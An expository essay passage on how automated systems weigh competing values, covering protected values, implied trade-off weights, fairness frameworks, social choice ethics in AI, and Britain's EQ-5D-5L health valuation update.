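In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described *protected values*, which people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. People who hold one often object to a small violation as strongly as to a large one. A resident might say that no saving justifies cutting the power to someone on a home ventilator. If the resident rejects every such plan, no finite weight on that harm fits the answers. The refusal also violates the continuity axiom if the resident would not accept even a tiny chance of a death in return for a saving.

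Asking people for a price can offend them. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported an experiment about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants thought less of an administrator who saved the child after long deliberation than of one who did so quickly. When the choice was between two children, they thought better of the administrator for deliberating longer. A survey that asks residents to put a price on a neighbour's ventilator may therefore get no answer from the people who care most about it.

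Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who said a value must never be traded off often gave up that claim when asked to think of counterexamples. Chang describes an emergency-room doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16, but spends some of those extra hours on good meals. We don't conclude that the doctor has misjudged the value of life.

Raz thinks other refusals have a deeper basis. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, and for Raz, refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. Chang replies that people refuse the trade in only one direction. They won't sell a friend, but they would give up money for a friendship if they could. That suggests friendship ranks above money, at least up to some sum. A designer can represent a one-way refusal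 with a limit or a priority rule, without inventing a price.

### The weights a system has anyway

The town's control program must choose a plan. Suppose it now has a third option, a compromise between the other two, and measures fairness by the longest outage.

| Plan | Cost | Longest outage |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | $40,000 | 6 hours |
| Compromise | $45,000 | 4 hours |
| Even | $52,000 | 2 hours |

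A weighted score picks the cheap plan if an hour of outage is valued at less than $2,500, the compromise between $2,500 and $3,500, and the even plan above that. A program that always picks the compromise therefore behaves as if an hour were worth between $2,500 and $3,500, even if nobody chose that value. Similarly, the old lung rules traded 25 points of medical priority for about 143 miles. Defenders of numerical scoring argue that systems make such trades anyway, so it is better to write the rate down where people can inspect, test and change it.

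Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, offer a procedure for doing this. Designers, with the people affected, answer six questions:

- How much does the decision maker gain or lose from each decision?
- How much do the people it affects gain or lose?
- Which groups should be compared?
- Which members of those groups have equal claims?
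- What distribution among them would be just?
- How much fairness should give way when it conflicts with the decision maker's gain?

In one example, a bank decides who gets a loan. A borrower who repays gets a utility of +10, and one who defaults gets −5. An applicant who is refused a loan gets −1 if they would have repaid it and 0 if they would have defaulted. The fairness score is the average utility of men who would repay or of women who would repay, whichever is lower. These values are made up for illustration, but anyone who disagrees with them can change them and see how the results differ.

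This is a good argument for stating weights, but it doesn't establish that the weights measure fairness. A rule with no weights, such as "take the cheapest plan with no outage over five hours", also picks the compromise. If the compromise rose to $60,000 and the even plan to $70,000, a program with a weight of $3,000 an hour would switch to the cheap plan, while the five-hour rule would stay with the compromise. The implied price describes what the program did with one set of options, and it need not match anyone's view of fairness.

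A rate would be stronger evidence if it stayed about the same under different survey methods and predicted people's judgements of new plans. Publishing a weight doesn't supply that evidence. The weights in the Dutch driving formula were all published, yet it scored a legal death as better than an illegal injury, which its participants probably did not want.

A weight can be useful even if it doesn't measure anything. As Chang notes, Aristotle thought some goods were too different to share a true unit, but hinted that a stipulated unit, such as money, might do for "practical purposes". The US organ network treated the weight on distance this way, raising it so that hospitals would follow the list. The right test of such a weight is whether it leads to better allocations.

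### Choosing without a single score

The town could also choose among the three plans without a weighted total.

| Method | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit outages to five hours, then minimise cost | Compromise | Why five hours, and what to do if no plan complies |
| Put the shortest outage first and use cost to break ties | Even plan | Whether any saving could justify a longer outage |
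| Report cost and outage separately | All three remain | The whole choice |
| Rank only the pairs that people can rank | Cheap plan ruled out | Compromise or even plan |
| Keep rival weights of $2,800 and $5,000 an hour | Cheap plan ruled out | Compromise or even plan |

Hard limits suit protected values, such as power for ventilators. They work badly for values that come in degrees, because a five-hour limit treats a ten-minute outage the same as one of four hours and 59 minutes. Strict priority gives small differences too much weight. It would still choose the even plan if that plan cost $5 million and shortened the longest outage by only a minute. Cost would hardly ever matter, because it would only break exact ties, which are rare. Treating small differences as ties can produce circular preferences, as the rule in SEED-SET's grid prompt could.

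Separate scores at least make it possible to eliminate any plan that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the other. The plans that remain form the *Pareto front*. Hertweck and colleagues plot one for the bank, with profit on one axis and the fairness score on the other. Most of the lending rules on it would lose money. Among the profitable ones, they identify a few that are nearly as fair as the bank can afford. Beyond those, a small gain in profit requires a large loss of fairness. Their framework has "no principled solution" for the final choice, so the bank and the borrowers' representatives have to make it. An autonomous program needs a single point to act on, so someone would have to pick it in advance.

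A partial ranking can still narrow the choice. Suppose the residents agree that the compromise is better than the cheap plan but can't rank the even plan against either. The economist Amartya Sen's rule allows any option that is not worse than another available one, which leaves the compromise and the even plan. But if the program chooses repeatedly, it could switch from the compromise to the even plan, and later from the even plan to the cheap one. Each switch is allowed on its own, but the town ends up with a plan that everyone agrees is worse than the one it started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for someone who keeps changing careers. The program can avoid it by keeping a record of the plans it has given up and never switching to a plan that is worse than one of them.

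Taken together, the two rival weights produce this same partial ranking. At $2,800 an hour, the compromise plan ranks first, the cheap plan second and the even plan third, while at $5,000 an hour the even plan moves to first, ahead of the compromise and then the cheap plan. The only ranking common to both orders is the compromise above the cheap plan.

Rival utilities have an advantage when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the evening is equally likely to be windy or calm. Program X will run the compromise if it is windy and the even plan if it is calm, while program Y will do the reverse. X also saves $100 in either case. If the residents compare the programs one kind of weather at a time, they can't rank the two plans, even with the $100 saving. But both programs have the same chances of each plan, so X has the higher expected score under every rival utility, by exactly $100. The philosopher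 Caspar Hare, who devised this kind of case, argues that X is the right choice.

Adding a utility can reduce the number of pairs of plans that all the utilities rank in the same order. Suppose a third utility counts the total hours of darkness across all districts, and the totals are 6 for the cheap plan, 7 for the compromise and 8 for the even plan. The cheap plan is then best on both cost and darkness, but the three utilities no longer rank any pair of plans in the same order. The program needs a default for such evenings, and the default determines who loses power. If it repeats last night's plan, for example, the district that was dark last night will be dark again.

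### A measure for every theory of justice

In *Quantitative Fairness*, Riehl, Makridis and Kouvelas (2024) propose a framework meant to be neutral between theories of justice. It has a separate formula for each of six principles, including equality, proportion and the greater good. In one of their examples, two fishermen share a day's catch of seven fish. A worked 8 hours and caught two, and B worked 12 hours and caught five. On the way home, A loses about 5 per cent of his share and B about 15 per cent.

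| Principle | Fish for A | Fish for B |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Difference (best result for the worst-off) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Proportion to hours worked | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Greater good (most fish reaching home) | 7 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (at least two fish each) | 2 to 5 | 5 to 2 |

The sixth principle, equality of opportunity, would require knowing why the two men worked different hours.

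The framework doesn't favour any principle, but each formula involves choices. The difference principle gives A and B 3.5 fish each only if it is applied to the fish handed over. If it were applied to the fish that reach home, A would get about 3.3 and B about 3.7. If shares were proportional to the catch instead of to hours, A would get two fish and B five.

Riehl and colleagues suggest that the decision maker could weight the principles or combine the rankings they produce. Weighting brings back the single scale, and combining the rankings raises Arrow's problem again, with principles in place of voters. The framework is more helpful where the principles agree. For example, giving A two fish ranks above giving A one under all five principles in the table.

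### Negotiating while the system runs

The methods described so far fix the rules before the system starts. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) want systems to negotiate some trade-offs as they run. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent monitoring gives better data but may disturb wildlife and intrude on people's privacy. The operator, nearby communities and others would negotiate over what the drone does within fixed limits set by aviation law and safety rules, without reducing privacy, fairness and sustainability to one utility. Autili and colleagues reject fixed priorities because stakeholders may dispute them and acceptable trade-offs change, for example with the season.

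Negotiation can produce bargains that a score for a single evening can't represent. For example, the outlying district might accept four dark hours tonight in return for none next week. But the paper is a research agenda and, by its own account, offers no concrete solution. Existing negotiation software deals mainly with prices and assumes that preferences share a common measure, so it would need the scale that negotiation is supposed to avoid.

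An agreement also depends on what happens to each side if the talks fail. If the cheap plan is the default, the outlying district will lose power for six hours unless it reaches a deal, so it may accept five hours even if that is unfair. Autili and colleagues also ask how to account for people who are affected but can't or don't take part. The wildlife in the drone example can't negotiate, so its protection depends on the fixed limits and on whether any negotiator represents it.

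## Whose judgements should count

Someone has to choose which people a drone will negotiate with, just as someone has to choose whom to include in a survey or vote. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the need for such choices limits what asking the public can achieve. Baum criticises *social choice ethics*, the view that an AI system should follow the combined ethical views of society, on the grounds that society has many possible combined views, depending on how the designer combines them. This objection matters because designers may like social choice ethics for seeming to spare them from imposing their own values.

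### Three choices before the first question

Baum separates three decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

Even when everyone answers honestly, the choice of plan can depend on whose answers the designer counts and how. Suppose a tenth of the people in the town with winter power cuts live in the outlying district. They think an hour off the longest outage is worth $6,000, and everyone else thinks it is worth $2,000. The even plan wins if the designer values that hour at more than $3,000. Averaging over all residents gives $2,400, so the cheap plan wins. Counting the two areas equally gives $4,000 and asking only the district gives $6,000, so the even plan wins either way.

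Another poll can't settle whose judgements should count, because it would need its own rule about whom to include. Baum points out that women first got the vote in the United States and other countries when men voted to give it to them.

The way designers measure judgements can change the result as much as whose judgements they count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent, later benefits count for more than present ones, while at an infinite rate they count for nothing. Different ways of measuring one person's judgements can also give conflicting results. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from her questionnaire answers will save energy.

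Baum illustrates aggregation with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from everyone who wrote to it. The people who wrote the most had the most influence, and they taught it to be obscene.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel agrees that social choice seems unable to settle these questions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, add that combining people's views only moves the moral commitments to another part of the design, often where they are hard to see. Whoever makes the choices can also bias the result. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum includes fertility policy among the possible means, because it changes which people exist to be consulted.

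Consultation is still useful, because a designer who asks the residents for a weight imposes less than one who makes it up. Baum accepts this weaker defence. The designer can also check whether the choice of standing affects the result. If the district's figure were $5,000 and everyone else's $3,500, all three ways of counting would lead to the even plan, so there would be no need to decide which one was right.

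Other researchers expect more from social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual views. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should use the theory to handle conflicting feedback when they train chatbots. They treat choosing who gives the feedback as part of the problem. Their position is compatible with Baum's, because a developer can learn from the theory that a rule lets the majority win every dispute but still has to decide whether that is acceptable and whom to ask. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* likewise describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's diverse values, so the procedure itself has to be fair.

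### Who has a claim to be heard

The democratic case for asking everyone is that people who have to live with a system should have a say in it, and its programmers have no special right to a larger one. However, a majority who keep their heating can outvote a district that will lose it. Designers also have to decide who "everyone" is. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections routinely exclude children. A designer might also want to exclude people who would teach a car to drive dangerously, but would then have to decide who counts as such a person. Baum notes that ideas of who is mad or unfit have changed dramatically over time.

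Asking only the people affected gives influence to those who will bear the harm, and they often know things about it that nobody else does. For example, a resident on a home ventilator knows how long its battery lasts. But it is hard to tell who is affected. Baum cites a finding that a driverless car's energy efficiency can vary by 13 per cent depending on its programming, and a difference that large across the world's fleet would affect almost everyone. People who will suffer the harm also have a reason to exaggerate it, especially if others will pay to prevent it.

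People who pay for a system have a reason to notice costs that others ignore, and owners can refuse to buy a system they dislike. But a car that learns its driving style only from its occupants may drive fast, because they save time while other people are exposed to the pollution. Giving influence to payers also favours the rich. When taxes fund a public service, nearly every adult is a payer, so the argument for consulting payers is another reason to ask everyone.

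Experts and operators know more about consequences. A grid engineer can say whether rotating the power cuts will damage the switches, which most residents can't. But the engineer can't work out from that knowledge how many dollars an hour without power is worth, and operators may prefer whichever plan is easiest to run. It is sensible for experts to predict the results and for others to judge them. Even then, someone has to choose which results to predict, as the kidney committee did.

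Young children, future people and animals may have a great deal at stake, but they can't answer a survey. Parents usually look after their children's interests. Future people have weaker protection, because studies typically find that people value future events less than present ones. For animals, Baum gives the example of livestock, which robots already manage in some places. A robot that learned its values only from farm managers might treat the animals worse than a sympathetic farmhand would.

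The usual remedy is a proxy who speaks for the absent group. A language model that stands in for a resident is also a proxy, but the resident can correct it, which a cow or a future person cannot do. If every future person had an equal vote, their proxies would outvote everyone alive on every question. Similarly, the owner of an AI system with a vote could outvote everyone else by copying it. Fixed limits, like those on the monitoring drone, avoid this problem, though living people still have to set them.

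Designers can also divide influence among several groups, as the Pittsburgh food charity did with its votes. The participants set each group's share of the votes, though the researchers had already decided who would participate.

### Patients or the public

Health economists have argued for decades about whose judgements should count, because their surveys help determine which treatments patients can get. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses these surveys when it judges whether treatments offer the health service value for money.

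Much of this work uses the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version rates each on five levels, from no problems to the most severe, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that a *value set* turns each state into a utility, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death.

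The utilities come from *time trade-off*. An interviewer describes a state and asks the respondent to compare ten years in that state with fewer years in full health. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. If that happens at seven years, the utility of the state is 7/10 = 0.7. For a state that seems worse than death to the respondent, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in that state. If the respondent finds these twenty years only as good as four years in full health, the utility of the state is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6.

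According to *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, George Torrance designed the time trade-off method as a simpler alternative to questions about gambles. The method counts every year equally. Someone who cares little about distant years will give them up readily, so the health state will look worse than that person thinks it is.

Multiplying utility by time gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. Ten years at a utility of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs, and NICE compares treatments by their cost per extra QALY.

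Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it a near-universal finding that patients mostly rate their own health higher than the public rates the same EQ-5D state. The size of the gap depends on the question. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) includes a meta-analysis of 30 studies, written with Anne Stiggelbout. With time trade-off, patients' values were 0.05 higher on average. The gap was 0.02 when both groups valued a written description and 0.24 in the three comparisons where patients valued their own health. Peeters and Stiggelbout warn against relying on this contrast, which was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

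If the larger figure is right, using patients' own ratings can put them at a disadvantage. Suppose the public rates a health state at 0.50, the patients living in it rate it at 0.74, and two treatments cost £10,000 each.

| Treatment | Using the public's value | Using the patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Restores full health for one year | 0.50 QALYs, at £20,000 each | 0.26 QALYs, at about £38,000 each |
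| Adds one year of life in the same state | 0.50 QALYs, at £20,000 each | 0.74 QALYs, at about £13,500 each |

Patients who cope well make a cure look like poor value and a longer life look like good value.

Adaptation to a health state is used to argue both for and against relying on patients' values rather than the public's. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 publications and found 16 kinds of argument for using patients' values and 19 for using the public's. The main argument for patients is that they know what the state is like. Healthy people tend to imagine the shock of losing their sight, not the later years in which they would learn new skills and find new interests. But some patients adapt by expecting less. A man may sincerely rate his health highly because he has stopped hoping to leave the house, but that rating is a poor reason to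 spend less on helping him get outside.

The main argument for using the public's judgements is that the public pays. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) also describes practical obstacles to asking patients. The sickest may be unable to answer, and asking a dying person to trade years of life for an imaginary recovery could be cruel. In a Swedish survey where about 46,000 people reported on their own health, only about 46 (0.1 per cent) reported the worst level of mobility. Patients also have to imagine full health, which someone with a long illness may barely remember.

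A third argument for using the public's judgements is that patients have a vested interest. Patients who wanted a new painkiller could help their case by rating their pain as unbearable. Members of the public have less reason to do this, because few of them know which illness they will have.

The public pays for health care, so it has a claim to decide how much to spend and on whom, but people who pay don't necessarily know what chronic pain is like. Patients could rate how bad a health state is, and the public could decide how much priority to give it. Brazier and colleagues discuss a compromise in which members of the public learn about patients' experience before they answer.

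The choice isn't only between patients and the general public, since the Swedish survey asked members of the public to value their own health. Patients also disagree with one another. In *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*, Ludwig, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues surveyed 1,700 people with diabetes or rheumatism in Germany and Spain. These patients gave more weight than the public to mobility, self-care and usual activities, and less to pain and anxiety. In South Korea, patients seem to differ from the public in the opposite direction. *Relative importance of the EQ-5D five dimensions among patients with chronic diseases* warns that using the public's values there could give treatments for severe pain and anxiety too low a priority.

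Countries differ on whose judgements they use. In 1996 an expert panel in Washington recommended using the general public's preferences to allocate resources, and NICE requires values from a representative sample of the UK population. Sweden's agency for dental and pharmaceutical benefits prefers the judgements of people who have the condition. *Developing an Australian utility value set*, a study of a dental questionnaire for very young children, points out that the children can neither complete it nor value the states it describes, so adults have to do both.

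### Britain's new value set

Until 2026 NICE relied on values collected in the early 1990s for an older, three-level questionnaire. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) produced values for the five-level version from interviews with 996 people in England. NICE declined to use them after independent reviewers criticised some of the interviews and the handling of inconsistent answers. Those criticisms are still disputed.

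For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues then interviewed 1,200 adults from all four UK nations. They asked about 102 of the 3,125 health states and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Patients helped shape the study, but the values came from the public. Anxiety or depression and usual activities now have more influence on the score. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar, 2026), NICE has used the new values for its standard analyses of adult treatments since 27 August 2026.

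NICE commissioned a test of the new values on 39 past decisions. The researchers picked the cases to cover a broad range of diseases, but did not design the sample to match NICE's work exactly.

| Type of medicine | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 12% lower |
| Other conditions, extends life | 9% lower |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | 59% higher |

The last group includes medicines for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. In every decision, the new values raised the total QALYs both with and without the medicine. As with the two £10,000 treatments, higher values for life with an illness favour medicines that prolong life over those that only improve its quality.

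NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, and says it will promote the flexibility its methods already allow. The drug industry's trade body examined 71 decisions and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The industry has a financial interest, but its results follow the same pattern as NICE's.

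Cheng and colleagues' figures suggest that how judgements are measured can matter as much as whose judgements count. They scored the answers of the same 7,169 people in England in several ways. The average was 0.833 when they converted the answers to the old values, as NICE used to do, and 0.891 with the new ones. The difference of 0.058 is about as large as Peeters's average gap between patients and others, although both sets of values came from the British public.

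### Surveys, discussions and arguments

A one-off survey is cheap, can reach a representative sample and gives everyone the same question. But it may record a first reaction to something the respondent has never thought about. Rowen and colleagues allowed for this in a small way by letting respondents mark answers they would reconsider, then excluding those answers.

Organisers of informed deliberation give people evidence and time to discuss it before they answer. The political scientist James Fishkin has run many *deliberative polls*, which survey a sample of the public before and after a weekend of briefings and discussion. Participants' opinions often change. Explaining a view can be enough to change it, as happened with four of the 20 Americans interviewed about kidney allocation.

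A changed judgement isn't necessarily a better one. Baum points to groupthink and to favouritism within groups, and notes that people working largely alone have produced much of the best moral philosophy. Longer reflection can also lead to alarming conclusions. The philosopher David Benatar concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children, which would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Baum thinks the view before reflection was better in this case, though judging that requires a moral standard from outside the process.

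Some improvements in people's judgements are easier to check than others. If people underestimate how well patients adapt, researchers can see whether a briefing corrects the mistake. They could separate the effects of briefing and discussion by randomly assigning people to receive no briefing, only the briefing, or the briefing and a discussion of it. If discussion changed people's values without correcting any factual errors, a designer would have to decide whether they had heard good reasons or given in to confident speakers.

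A third approach collects stakeholders' reasons instead of their votes. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a program, a later version of which is called the Jiminy advisor. The program first looks for an action that every stakeholder considers ethical. If there isn't one, it compares their arguments.

In one example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

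| Argument | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Tell the parents, and then don't tell the police |
| B | Law | The smoking is illegal, so tell the police |
| C | Manufacturer | Protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report |
| D | Teenager | If the use is medical, it doesn't count as illegal |
| E | Sensors and background knowledge | The use is recreational |

The program looks for the largest sets of arguments that don't conflict with each other and that can counter every objection to them. E defeats D, and B conflicts with A and C. That leaves two sets, one with B and E and the other with A, C and E. The program chooses between them using a ranking of the values behind the arguments: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the customer's good and health.

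Under what Liao and colleagues call the democratic principle, one set of values beats another if it can match each of the other's values with one that ranks at least as high, and the other set can't do the same. B rests on legality, which ranks above privacy, so the house calls the police. If privacy ranked above legality, the house would not call them. Under the "elitist" principle, the two sets tie because both include health, the lowest value. The result therefore depends on both the ranking and the principle. Liao and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the ranking, so Baum's question of standing applies to whoever wrote it.

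The method has an advantage over voting. If the sensors showed that the use was medical, D would defeat B and the house would not call the police, however highly legality ranked. In a vote, that fact would matter only if it changed enough people's minds. The method's explanation is also more useful than a total score, because the family can see which claim defeated theirs and challenge it.

An argument has the same force whether one person or a million people make it. This protects a small group with a good reason, but it also means widespread opposition counts for no more than a single objection. Liao and colleagues leave the number of stakeholders and their relative importance to future work.
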